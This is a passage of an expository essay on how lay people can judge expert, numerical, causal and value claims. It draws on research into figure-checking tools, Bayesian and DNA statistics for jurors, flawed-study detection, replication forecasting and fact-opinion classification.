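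Independence among experts may be the hardest to judge, because scientists have good reason to rely on each other. A biologist, for example, accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. To tell whether critics are right to call the consensus in climate science groupthink, a novice would have to know how much reliance is normal in that field. Track records are also hard to judge, since experts may disagree about which predictions came true. Levy's example is the dispute over whether COVID-19 lockdowns did more good than harm. Levy adds that when a track record is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute.

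Levy concludes that cues such as credentials only extend the trust people already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust an expert with a degree from one of them, and someone who trusts a rival institution will trust its experts. Both check credentials conscientiously, but one of them may end up with false beliefs.

In *Non experts*, which presents an argument rather than experimental results, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) note that no systematic empirical account exists of how novices choose which experts to trust. They criticise Goldman for assuming that novices are competent and unbiased. They also describe the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's more hopeful view that anyone with internet access and basic research skills can judge whom to believe about climate change. On her view, such a person could discover, for instance, that those who deny human-caused warming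 avoid peer review.

Thomas Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* contains perhaps the best reply to Levy, although it doesn't address Levy's paper. Grundmann gives up most of the five cues. He gives almost no weight to skill in debate and little to awards and citations, and he thinks track records help only in fields that make predictions a lay person can verify. Under the two-step rule that remains, the novice first identifies the scientists who work on the question, assuming that training, competition and criticism have selected reasonably competent people, and then looks for a view that a large majority of them share. The novice should drop that assumption on learning of fraud or the suppression of dissent, as in the Soviet Union under Lysenko.

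Grundmann applies the rule to a German dispute over nitrogen oxides, the exhaust gases that had led to talk of banning diesel cars from cities. In January 2019, two professors argued on television about whether small amounts were harmful. The chest specialist Dieter Köhler was quick and clear. He argued, among other things, that smokers inhale about a million times as much and would die within months if the official limit made sense. The epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited many numbers and studies. According to Grundmann, viewers didn't know what to think, and Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. Yet they could have learned from a quick look at Wikipedia that Wichmann did research on these gases and Köhler, a hospital director, did not. The great majority of specialists also agreed with Wichmann.

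The rule would have helped these viewers because it replaces a question about toxicology with questions about people, some of which anyone can answer by looking them up. It doesn't fully answer Levy, since it works only for viewers who already trust science. Someone who thought the whole field exaggerated the danger to win funding would learn nothing from its consensus. The rule also depends on what a search returns. Wikipedia had accurate pages about both men, but on a topic with few reliable pages, a viewer who looked up the experts could be misled like the people in Aslett and colleagues' experiments.

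## Numerical claims

Some numerical claims are easy for non-experts to check. A person who can't choose between two toxicologists can still add up a column of figures. But judging a number can involve four tasks: reading the figure off a source, computing it from data, choosing what to divide by, and working out what a probability implies. Someone who can do the first may still fail at the others.

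### Reading a figure and computing one

The International Energy Agency checks every statistic in its annual report by hand. *Scrutinizer* (Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues, 2020) presents software to speed this up. The paper reports that the 2018 edition had more than 600 pages and contained 1,539 statistical claims. Three specialists checked each claim, and a single claim took several minutes.

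One sentence from the report gives world electricity demand in 2017 as 22,200 terawatt-hours. The agency's table lists 22,209, so anyone with the table open can confirm the figure by rounding. The sentence also puts the growth in demand at 3%, which can be checked by dividing the 2017 figure by the 2016 one. Its last claim is that only solar thermal energy grew faster, and checking that requires repeating the calculation for every other fuel. A lay judge would also have to find the right tables among hundreds.

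Some claims use a word where a reader would expect a number. For example, one sentence says that oil use "scarcely grows" in the 15 years after 2025. In the agency's projections, the relevant figure rises from 44.707 to 44.903 million barrels a day. The software's proposed calculation divides the increase by 16, counting both the first and the last year, which gives 0.012 million barrels a day per year. Dividing by the 15 years in between gives 0.013. The difference hardly matters here, but a person still has to decide whether "scarcely" fairly describes either rate.

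### Finding wrong figures with and without a tool

Jo, Trummer and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets*, recomputed 392 figures in 53 public articles, including news stories and Wikipedia pages. They found that 12% of the figures were wrong and that 17 of the articles had at least one error. Many of the errors were small. One article said that two politicians had given money to 64 candidates, when the data listed 63. Another, about suspensions in American football, reported three lifetime bans for repeated substance abuse, but the data listed four because the journalists had updated it after publication without changing the text.

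In principle, anyone could find such errors by counting rows. To test this with ordinary people, Jo and colleagues asked 50 paid online workers to check a news article about airline passengers against a spreadsheet of its data, and another 50 to check it with AggChecker, the researchers' own tool. Only 13 people in the spreadsheet group and 19 in the AggChecker group replied. The researchers then doubled the pay to 50 cents and cut the task to two sentences from a different article, with few enough data entries to count by hand. This time all 100 took part.

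| Task | Method | Share of wrong figures that workers found | Share of flagged figures that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | Spreadsheet | 0% | 0% |
| Whole article | AggChecker | 56% | 53% |
| Two sentences | Spreadsheet | 42% | 95% |
| Two sentences | AggChecker | 86% | 96% |

The 0% is striking but based on very little evidence. The article was one of six used in another test, and those six contained three wrong figures in total, so it had at most three. Workers were also paid 25 cents to check more than 15 claims, so some probably didn't try very hard. The second task had better pay, less text and less data, so we can't tell which of these helped.

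The 42% seems the more worrying result for lay checking, because people who had only two sentences to check and data small enough to count by hand still missed more than half of the errors.

 Workers with a spreadsheet rarely flagged a correct figure, so nearly all of their mistakes were false acceptances.

AggChecker did most of the work that the spreadsheet left to workers. They no longer had to do any counting, but they still had to decide what each sentence meant. For each figure in the text, the tool generates possible queries, which are instructions to count, add up or average certain rows. For the statement that one lifetime ban was for gambling, the right query counts the rows with an indefinite suspension and "gambling" as the reason. The tool runs thousands of queries and ranks them by how well they fit the surrounding words, the theme of the article and the stated number. It then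 colours each figure according to how likely it is to be wrong. Hovering over a figure shows a plain-language description of the best query, and the user can choose a different one if it doesn't match the sentence.

That decision matters because the tool makes many mistakes on its own. Across all 392 figures, it caught 70.8% of the errors, but only 36.2% of the figures it flagged were wrong. When eight people, seven of them computer science students, used it on six articles, they found every error, and 91.4% of the figures they flagged were wrong. The articles differed, so the comparison is rough, but the users seem to have overruled many false alarms. They may be worse at noticing when the tool wrongly accepts a figure. Since most published figures are right, the tool favours queries whose result matches the text, and a wrong figure can pass if another plausible query happens to produce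 it.

A similar division of work may suit figures that an AI model has calculated. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies how to display a model's worked maths solutions so that people can find the errors. Such a display can help people find a wrong step, but it cannot help them notice that a sound calculation answers the wrong question.

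### What to divide by

The football data contains one lifetime ban for gambling. It is one of the four lifetime bans the article counted (25%) and one of the five suspensions for gambling (20%). Gambling suspensions make up 1.9% of all suspensions. A judge can confirm each percentage by counting, but the percentages measure different things: why players get lifetime bans, how harshly the league punishes gambling, and how common gambling cases are. A judge who correctly confirms the 25% could still mistake it for the chance that a gambler receives a lifetime ban.

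The resident's 18% in the speed-limit example, the fall from 400 injuries to 328, raises the same problem. Suppose that the city has 200,000 residents and that traffic fell from 200 million to 180 million kilometres a year. The same two counts then give several correct results:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How far did injuries fall? | 72 ÷ 400 | 18% |
| How much higher were they before the change? | 72 ÷ 328 | 22% |
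| How far did injuries per million kilometres fall? | From 2.00 to 1.82 | 9% |
| How far did the yearly risk per resident fall? | From 0.200% to 0.164% | 0.036 percentage points |

Adjusting for the drop in traffic halves the 18% fall. But a judge has to think to ask how far people drove, and the council report may not include that figure. A debater who wanted the limit extended would naturally quote the 18%, and an opponent might prefer the 0.036 percentage points. The judge could confirm both and still not know which to use. These calculations also don't show whether the year with 400 was typical or whether the limit caused the fall.

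### What a positive test means

Probabilities are harder again, because the most tempting way of reading them is often wrong. Suppose that 1% of people have an illness, that a test detects 90% of those who have it, and that it also comes back positive for 9% of healthy people. Many people would assume that someone who tests positive is probably ill. It is easier to see why this is wrong with whole numbers of people:

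| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy | 89 | 901 | 990 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 people who test positive, 9 are ill, so a positive result means illness about 9% of the time. The 90% has the wrong denominator for this question, since it is a share of the people who are ill and not of those who test positive. With percentages, one has to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

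(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = about 0.09

Psychologists call counts like those in the table *natural frequencies*. McDowell and Jacobs published a meta-analysis of many experiments on such problems in 2017. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) report in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* that an average of 4% of people solved them with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies therefore help a great deal, but about three-quarters of people still get the wrong answer.

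Weber and colleagues asked participants to write down their calculations and found that many had turned the counts back into percentages, which made the problem hard again. They attribute this to habit, since German schools teach probability mainly with percentages and fractions, and some students may think that simple counting isn't proper mathematics.

Training can help specialists, at least. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* cites a study of 160 gynaecologists, of whom only 21% could work out from percentages how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. After they learned to translate percentages into natural frequencies, 87% could. Medical training and seeing such results at work had evidently not been enough to teach most of them this.

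The 24% is probably too low for a judge who is shown a finished answer. Participants had to find the solution, whereas a judge who sees the table and the statement "9 of the 98" only has to follow it. But a judge can follow the calculation without knowing how common the illness is, and will usually have to take that figure on trust, even though the answer depends on it. If 100 of the 1,000 people were ill instead of 10, there would be 90 correct positive results and 81 false ones, and a positive result would mean illness 53% of the time.

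### Jurors and DNA statistics

When a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, an expert usually states the *random-match probability*, the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would also match. If it is 1%, jurors can misinterpret it in two ways. In the *prosecutor's fallacy*, they conclude that the suspect is 99% likely to be the source. This is like reasoning that because nearly all Peruvians speak Spanish, nearly all Spanish speakers are Peruvian. In the *defence attorney's fallacy*, they reason that if 100 people in the area would match, the suspect is just one of 100 and the match is worthless. But the match has ruled out 99% of the population, and there may be other evidence against the suspect.

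*Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) tested how members of a jury pool handle such numbers. The 480 participants had reported for jury duty in Delaware but weren't needed that day. In 60 juries of eight, they watched a 70-minute film of a bank robbery trial and then deliberated. The main evidence was that mitochondrial DNA from two hairs in a discarded sweatshirt matched the defendant's. This type of DNA is less distinctive than the DNA in the cell nucleus.

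The experts disagreed about how many other people would match. The prosecution's expert said that one white man in 5,072 had this DNA type, or six in the area. The defence's expert pointed out that the laboratory didn't rule people out over a single small difference. Under that rule, 10 men in 5,072 could have been the source, or 57 in the area. Both experts used the same 5,072 and the same population, but they counted different people as a match. To choose between six and 57, a juror had to understand the laboratory's rule as well as the arithmetic.

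Most jurors accepted the defence's criticism. Many also leaned towards the argument that the match was worthless because there were dozens of possible sources, while fewer committed the prosecutor's fallacy. Kaye and colleagues conclude that such statistics don't overwhelm jurors. That seems fair, but the comparison between the two fallacies is lopsided, because the defence lawyer in the film argued for the first and the prosecutor carefully avoided suggesting the second. The experiment therefore partly measured how well a bad statistical argument works when an advocate makes it.

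A short calculation shows what was wrong with the argument. Kaye and colleagues give this rule for a test that always matches the true source:

odds after the match = odds before the match ÷ random-match probability

Suppose a juror had put the odds that the hairs were the defendant's at 1 to 10, based on the other evidence. The match would raise those odds to about 51 to 1, a probability of 98%, using the defence's figure of 10 in 5,072, and to about 507 to 1 using the prosecution's figure. The defence's criticism was reasonable, but it made much less difference than many jurors seem to have thought.

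How an expert words a statistic can matter as much as its size. Times Higher Education describes an experiment in which Jonathan Koehler gave mock jurors the same DNA evidence in different words. Of those who read a percentage, such as a 0.1% chance that the suspect would match by coincidence, 56% thought the suspect 99% likely to be the source. Of those who read a frequency, such as one in 1,000, in wording that drew attention to other people who might match, only 10% thought so. The frequency format didn't clearly make people more accurate, since the right answer also depends on the other evidence. But the experiment shows that an advocate can change the verdict by choosing between two correct descriptions of the same number.

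Nance and Morris, in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, are more hopeful that wording can help. Their mock jurors generally gave a match too little weight, and some ways of explaining the statistic reduced this error without encouraging the prosecutor's fallacy. But the jurors handled laboratory errors badly. According to Kaye and colleagues, the random-match probability was 1 in 40,000, and some groups also learned that the laboratory wrongly reported a match once in 1,000 tests. An innocent person was therefore about 40 times as likely to match through a laboratory error as by coincidence, so jurors should have given the match much less weight. Where learning the error rate had any effect, it made them more confident of guilt.

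Jurors may also reach a verdict without understanding the statistic. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials* cites interviews with jurors from six criminal trials in New South Wales. The jurors who admitted finding the DNA evidence difficult had still voted to convict. Other evidence may have justified those convictions. If it didn't, the jurors had deferred to the expert on the number that decided the case.

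## Causal claims

A number can be correct and have the right denominator without showing what caused it. To judge whether the lower speed limit reduced injuries, a resident has to compare injuries in the year after the change with how many there would have been under the old limit, given the same streets, drivers and weather. That second number can't be observed, so the resident has to estimate it from other streets or earlier years.

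The estimate can be wrong for several reasons. There may be nothing to compare with. Something else may have changed too, such as the price of petrol. Cause and effect may be reversed. Streets with low limits may have more injuries than other streets because councils lower the limit where people get hurt. Or the change may be due to chance.

### The comparison streets

Suppose that all the injuries in the report happened on the streets with the new limit, and that the city also has counts for similar streets that kept the old one:

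| | Year before | Year after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets with the new limit | 400 | 328 | 18% |
| Comparison streets | 500 | 425 | 15% |

If injuries in the first group had followed the trend on the comparison streets, they would have fallen by 15%, to 340, without the new limit. The actual count was 328, so the estimated effect of the limit is 12 fewer injuries, or 3 percentage points of the 18% fall. The remaining drop of 60 would have happened anyway, perhaps because of milder weather or safer cars.

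Even the 12 could be due to chance. If injuries happen independently of one another, streets that average 340 a year will often record 18 more or fewer (18 is roughly the square root of 340). All four counts vary in this way, and the usual 95% range for the effect runs from a 21% reduction to a 17% increase, so we can't tell from these data whether the limit worked.

The comparison is also fair only if the two groups of streets were alike to begin with. If the council chose streets for the new limit because they had just had an unusually bad year, injuries there would probably have fallen further than elsewhere even if the limit had not changed.

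A judge who sees only the first row of the table can't raise any of this. The 18% is large and correct, and nothing about it suggests that a second row exists. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 people a hypothetical situation to judge, with either all the relevant information or about half of it. Those with half tended to assume they had enough. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* notes that alerting people to an omission can help, but someone must already know what is missing.

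### Flaws that jurors and judges notice

Courts face the same problem when an expert witness describes a study. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez tested in 2009 which flaws mock jurors notice, in an experiment that *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) describes. People eligible for jury service read about a lawsuit over a hostile workplace, in which an expert had studied whether sexualised advertisements affect how men behave towards women. The experimenters wrote four versions of the expert's study:

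- **Sound.** Men saw either sexualised or ordinary advertisements, at random. A woman who didn't know which they had seen then interviewed them.
- **No control group.** All the men saw sexualised advertisements.
- **Confound.** One woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest, so the interviewer could have caused any difference.
- **Experimenter bias.** The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen.

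The mock jurors rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but not above the other two flawed versions. Their verdicts were much the same whichever version they read.

*I Spy with My Little Eye* found the same pattern with 223 people in California and a different case, in which a defence expert described research on whether suggestive questions distort children's memories. In the version with a confound, only the children who heard suggestive questions were asked about minor details, so either difference could have caused their mistakes. When asked afterwards, 86% of the people who read this version correctly described who was asked what. In the version with experimenter bias, the interviewer had been told what the study was expected to find, and 90% of the people who read it knew this. Yet neither group rated the evidence significantly lower than people who read the sound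 version.

These jurors had the relevant facts and mostly remembered them, so they failed in reasoning from the evidence to a verdict. However, the experiment was designed to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one.

Jurors don't always notice a missing control group. In one earlier experiment, only those who enjoy effortful thinking noticed it. In another, jurors responded to the flaw only after an opposing expert had criticised the study's methods, and even then the difference was marginal. Austin and Kovera (2015) report in *Cross-examination educates jurors about missing control groups in scientific evidence* that questions from the opposing lawyer can also help.

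Judges are supposed to keep bad science away from jurors. In its 1993 *Daubert* ruling, the US Supreme Court told them to consider, among other things, whether a theory is falsifiable (whether some observation could show it to be wrong) and how often a method gives wrong results (its error rate). *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges about these criteria. According to *I Spy with My Little Eye*, only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates.

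Many judges can't define falsifiability, and an experiment from 2000 suggests that many can't recognise a bad study either. Judges read about an expert's study and decided whether to admit it as evidence. Of those who read a sound version, 17% would have admitted it, compared with 11% for a version without a control group, 17% for one with a confound and 24% for one with experimenter bias. The differences weren't significant. Legal training gives people plenty of practice in weighing arguments, but it apparently does little to help them judge a study's design. In a separate survey, nearly 80% of judges said that expert testimony was rarely too technical for them.

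### Reading a cause into a correlation

Many studies in the news have a comparison group, but its members chose to be in it. Children who play violent video games, for example, may differ from other children in ways that also make them more aggressive. Gaming and aggression would then be correlated, meaning they tend to occur together, even if the games have no effect.

Bleske-Rechek, Morrison and Heidtke (2015), in *Causal Inference from Descriptions of Experimental and Non-Experimental Research*, tested whether the public distinguishes between experimental and non-experimental evidence when drawing causal conclusions. Each participant read a short description of a study and selected the conclusions they thought followed from it. The researchers in the description had either assigned people to groups at random or only surveyed them. Participants drew causal conclusions equally often from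 both kinds of study.

Seifert, Harrington and colleagues (2022), in *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies*, add that the participants were people in restaurants and that 63% of them drew a causal conclusion from a survey. That figure would probably vary with the topic. It is more telling that random assignment made no difference to people's conclusions, because random assignment is the main reason to trust an experiment over a survey. Plausibility did make a difference. People were more willing to conclude that video games make children aggressive than that aggressive children play more video games, although a survey result would be consistent with both.

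In another experiment that Seifert and colleagues describe, online participants saw the grades of students who often ate breakfast and of those who seldom did. Between 67% and 76% agreed that students would get better grades if they ate breakfast more often. Some may have believed this already, so the figures don't show how many people the data misled.

Wording can make the error more likely. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* reports a randomised experiment on an online learning platform. Students were more likely to think a smoking study had shown a cause when its description included an explanation of the link with cancer. The researchers tested only this example, in which the causal claim is true.

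The smoking case also shows why "correlation is not causation" is too crude a rule for lay judges. Scientists could not ethically assign people to smoke for decades, but they still accepted the causal claim, partly because no plausible rival explanation remained. To reach that conclusion, a judge would need specialist knowledge of the rival explanations and how researchers ruled each one out.

Skill with numbers doesn't seem to be enough to judge causal claims. In *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, Perrin, Cho and colleagues (2025) gave 200 students excerpts from four real news stories, including one that linked watching television to dementia. The students rated how far they agreed that, according to the article, one thing caused the other, which the study counted as an error. Their average rating was 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 6. Students who did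 better on a test of scientific reasoning made this error less (a correlation of −0.28), but numeracy by itself was almost unrelated to it (−0.08). Perrin and colleagues think numeracy helps indirectly, by making people better at scientific reasoning. Some students who agreed may have been accurately reporting what a loosely worded article implied.

### Whether training and prompts help

Seifert and colleagues tried a short worksheet with 97 students in an advanced psychology course. It described a real study in which 84% of the best-paid workers had taken a second algebra course at school. Legislators in 20 US states had responded by making the course compulsory. The worksheet's questions covered what would happen without the requirement, why algebra might lead to a better job, and how students who chose algebra might differ from those who didn't.

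At first, 63% of the students thought the legislators had made a good decision. The worksheet suggested four rival explanations: that algebra students were smarter, were richer, went to better schools, or were going to college anyway. Of the students who had initially accepted the study or the decision, 60% found at least three of these plausible. Similarly, in the bat-and-ball and Linda puzzles, people could often follow an argument they hadn't thought of themselves.

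The students also criticised new studies before the worksheet, straight after it and a week later:

| | Before | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave more than one sound reason to doubt the causal claim | 31% | 47% | About the same |
| Rated a correlational study as supporting the causal claim | 48% | About the same | 37% |
| Average number of kinds of causal diagram drawn | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

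The improvement is encouraging for ten minutes' work, but Seifert and colleagues had no group that took the tests without the worksheet. Practice with similar questions, or anything else the students learned during those weeks, could explain some of the improvement. The students were also just the 40% of the class who volunteered for all three sessions.

The ratings may understate the students' ability. One student gave a study four out of five for supporting its claim, then wrote that it couldn't determine cause because it was correlational. Perhaps this student took "supports" to mean "is consistent with". A protocol that asks a lay judge only whether the evidence supports a causal claim could have the same ambiguity.

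Longer teaching may do more to reduce misreading. In an introductory psychology course that Seifert and colleagues cite, students misread correlational findings 28% of the time at the start of term and 7% at the end.

Explaining technical terms seems less useful. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave participants a glossary of research terms and made them answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The participants, about 180 with doctorates and about 180 without, then read fictional criminal cases, each with a summary of memory research that favoured the suspect.

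Lay people and people with doctorates both trusted large studies more. When a study had about 1,000 participants instead of about ten, lay people's confidence in it rose from 53 to 68 on a 100-point scale in one experiment and from 54 to 65 in another. People with doctorates also trusted replications, which repeat an earlier study, and meta-analyses, which combine many studies, somewhat more. Lay people did not, although they had just read what the terms meant.

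None of these features changed how guilty either group thought the suspect was. Jurors in a real trial would hear lawyers argue about the research and might respond differently. The lay participants were right to rely on sample size up to a point, since a larger sample reduces the role of luck, but even a survey of a million people can leave out the comparison needed to test a causal claim.

### Forecasting which findings will replicate

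Luck is hard to detect in a single study because a lucky result looks like a real one. Repeating the study with new data helps, because a finding that was only luck usually won't show up again. A failed replication doesn't prove the original finding false, though, since the new study may have missed a real effect or differed in some important way.

Many published findings fail to replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE, a programme that tested research across the social sciences. Of 164 papers, 49% replicated. Some papers contained several claims, and *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims (55%) replicated.

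Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict which of 27 well-known studies would replicate. Each participant read short descriptions in plain language, and some also learned how strong the original evidence was, such as "moderate". The published version, *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, reports 59% accuracy without this information and 67% with it.

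Participants' strongest opinions were much more reliable. Nine of the ten studies they trusted most replicated, and none of the four they trusted least did. They were divided on the other 13, five of which replicated. Lay people can apparently recognise some findings that are very likely or very unlikely to hold up. They may do so from everyday knowledge of how people behave, which would help less with a claim about proteins.

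Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, removed the plain-language descriptions. They paid 405 online workers to read the titles, abstracts and methods of 89 psychology papers, with about 50 workers per paper. The workers read carefully, giving the correct number of participants 92% of the time and largely agreeing about which sentence stated the main finding. But the average forecast for each of the 89 studies was that it would probably replicate, and only 36 did. The studies they rated as more likely to replicate did not replicate more often.

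The two experiments used different studies, so the plain descriptions may not explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues also left out the results sections because these contain many statistical terms, so the workers never saw how strong the evidence was.

Experts do better in some comparisons, though not by a wide margin. In four earlier projects that Wang and colleagues cite, surveys of researchers were right 66% of the time on average, and prediction markets, in which researchers bet on the outcomes, were right 73%. In SCORE, the two methods of collecting human forecasts reached 76% and 78% on their best measures. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports 84%, but for only 25 studies.

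Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, compared beginners and experienced people directly. The beginners were undergraduates, and the others were mostly graduate students and researchers. Both groups discussed each claim before making a final forecast. The table compares their results with those of the lay experiments:

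| Forecasters | Share of studies that replicated | Share of forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people with plain descriptions | 52% | 59% |
| Lay people also told how strong the evidence was | 52% | 67% |
| Online workers with the original text | 40% | 40% |
| Undergraduates, COVID-19 claims | 66% | 69% |
| Experienced participants, COVID-19 claims | 66% | 61% |

A forecast that every COVID-19 claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time, so neither group gained much from its discussions. With only 29 claims, the undergraduates' lead could easily be luck. A separate team forecast the same claims from the original studies' p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. This simple method was right 76% of the time. Hoogeveen's participants also did better when they knew the strength of the evidence, so giving judges that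 figure may help them more than asking them to read the paper.

### Causal claims that a lay judge can check

With a randomised comparison, the judge does not have to think up rival causes. Suppose the council picks 40 similar streets and draws lots to decide which 20 get the lower speed limit. Weather, petrol prices and causes that nobody has thought of should then affect both groups about equally. The judge still has to trust the draw and the injury counts, but can compare the two groups without knowing much about traffic.

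A study's description has to explain why random assignment matters, because Bleske-Rechek's readers didn't take it into account on their own. Seifert and colleagues describe an experiment by Steffens and others in which students rejected causal claims more often when the evidence was only correlational. Each report the students read stated that random assignment rules out other explanations, and whether that study could do so. Seifert and colleagues warn that the result may therefore overstate how well people avoid mistaking correlation for causation without help. But it gives someone preparing a claim for lay judges a good reason to include such an explanation, as long as it is true.

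A causal claim can also be turned into a prediction with a date, which anyone can check when that date arrives. The prediction must be one that would probably fail if the supposed cause had no effect. "Injuries will fall next year" doesn't qualify, because injuries fell by 15% on streets where the speed limit stayed the same. A better prediction is that next year injuries will fall by at least 10 percentage points more on the 20 streets with the new limit than on the other 20.

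Even that prediction could come true by luck. If the limit had no effect and each group had about as many injuries as the streets in the example, a gap that large in the limit's favour would still appear about 12% of the time. Counting injuries for three years before the change and three years after would reduce this to about 2%. Residents can check the prediction without doing this calculation, but somebody has to do it before the council chooses the date.

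## Value judgements

Suppose the prediction comes true and injuries fall much further on the 20 streets with the new limit than on the other 20. Two residents may agree that the limit works and still disagree about whether the city should extend it. "The city should extend the limit" is a *value claim*, a claim about what is good or bad or what somebody ought to do. Evidence about injuries and journey times is relevant to it, but it's much less clear what would count as checking it. A lay judge also has to recognize it as a value claim.

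### Telling values from facts

In *Is That Even Checkable?*, Merpert, Furman and colleagues (2017) gave 3,357 people an extract from an invented political speech and asked which of its eight statements were checkable. On average, people sorted 69% of the statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A short training session improved performance significantly. When the statements came from named politicians, people's own political affiliation made them slightly worse at the task.

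Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018) reports a survey that asked 5,035 American adults to tell five factual statements from five opinions. A statement counted as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not it was true. All five factual statements were recognised by 26% of people, and all five opinions by 35%. At least 72% got three or more right in each set, but half of people would do that by guessing.

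*Fact-opinion differentiation* (Mettler and Mondak, 2024) reports a 2019 survey that gave 2,500 Americans the same ten statements and two new ones. The average score was 59.9%, and 45.7% of people did no better than chance. One new statement was that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old. This is false, but it is a factual claim because evidence can refute it, and only 26% of people classified it as factual. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the others thought believers were wrong but entitled to their opinion. A judge who reasons this way would not check the evidence.

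People's mistakes also depend on what they already believe. One of the factual statements was that Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid make up the largest part of the US federal budget. Pew Research Center found that 82% of those who called it an opinion disagreed with it. Of those who called "Democracy is the greatest form of government" factual, 92% thought it was accurate. Many people seem to use "factual" to mean "true" and "opinion" to mean "I disagree". Democrats and Republicans therefore classify the same statements differently. For example, 89% of Democrats but only 63% of Republicans said it was a factual statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States.

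Some of this gap comes from people using the question to make a political point. Graham and Yair (2025), in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, ran four experiments in the US and Israel with 10,614 respondents. Some respondents said whether they agreed with a statement or thought it accurate before classifying it. This reduced the gap between political camps by 50–60% in the US and about 30% in Israel, but did not make classifications more accurate overall. Their explanation is that some people who knew the right answer had been giving a partisan one, while others had been right only because the right answer suited their side. Asking judges separately whether they agree with a claim is therefore worth doing, but it won't teach them which claims evidence can settle.

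The surveys may also understate how well people tell factual statements from opinions, because some of the official answers are debatable. Both surveys classified the statement that a $15 minimum wage "is essential for the health of the U.S. economy" as an opinion. But the effect of such a wage on employment is a causal question, and someone who called the statement factual may have been thinking of that part. Mettler and Mondak themselves now consider one of the "factual" statements borderline, because it says that the Islamic State group lost "a significant portion" of its territory. Many political claims mix a value with a fact in this way.

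### What people ask to have checked

Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues (2026), in *What Do People Want to Fact-Check?*, collected 2,473 statements that 457 people had submitted to an AI fact-checking system because they were unsure about them. A language model sorted the statements by type and classed 21.4% (roughly one in four, according to the abstract) as impossible to settle with evidence.

The model classified only 4.5% of the statements as normative, meaning that they expressed a value judgement or said what should happen. It considered 63% of those unverifiable, so value claims made up only about an eighth of the unverifiable statements. The rest included predictions and unsupported rumours, some of which people will eventually be able to check. One example, from the model's instructions, is the prediction that JD Vance will run for president in 2028. No human checked the model's labels,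 so these percentages are rough. People who know they are using a fact-checker may also avoid asking moral questions.

The fact-checking system scored every statement from 0 (false or unsupported) to 1 (true), and the value claims averaged 0.45. A score near 0.5 is supposed to mean that the evidence is mixed. Someone who asked whether it is wrong to tax the rich could therefore conclude that researchers had studied the question and found evidence on both sides. Ghafouri and colleagues warn about such spurious verdicts and recommend that these tools indicate when evidence can't settle a claim.

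### Whether a value claim has a right answer

The surveys assume that opinions cannot be true or false, and some philosophers agree. According to *expressivism*, someone who says that the city should extend the limit is expressing an attitude, not describing a fact. The best argument for this view is that people like the residents can still disagree after they have settled every question about the evidence. If there were a further fact about what the city should do, it seems that someone should be able to say what observation would reveal it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) take a similar view of hate speech in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They accept that some beliefs about what is hateful are more common than others, but think there is no single objective truth.

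The main difficulty for expressivism is that people reason with value claims as if they could be true. For example, someone might argue that it is wrong to endanger children to save a minute, that the old limit does this, and that the old limit is therefore wrong. This argument seems valid, but its validity is hard to explain if the first premise only expresses an attitude. Expressivists have offered replies, and their view still allows some checking. A judge can notice, for instance, that a resident applies a principle to other people's streets but not to their own.

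Other philosophers think that value claims can be true but that nobody can show a novice who is right. Nguyen (2018), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, contrasts this with fields where outsiders can identify experts. A driver can recognise a good mechanic because the car starts again. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work, which gives outsiders an indirect reason to trust physicists. Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if outsiders can't test its experts either directly or through another field. Morality is one of the most likely examples. Good moral advice leads to good actions, but someone with poor moral judgement won't recognise them as good. The philosopher Sarah McGrath similarly notes that there is no moral equivalent of an eye exam.

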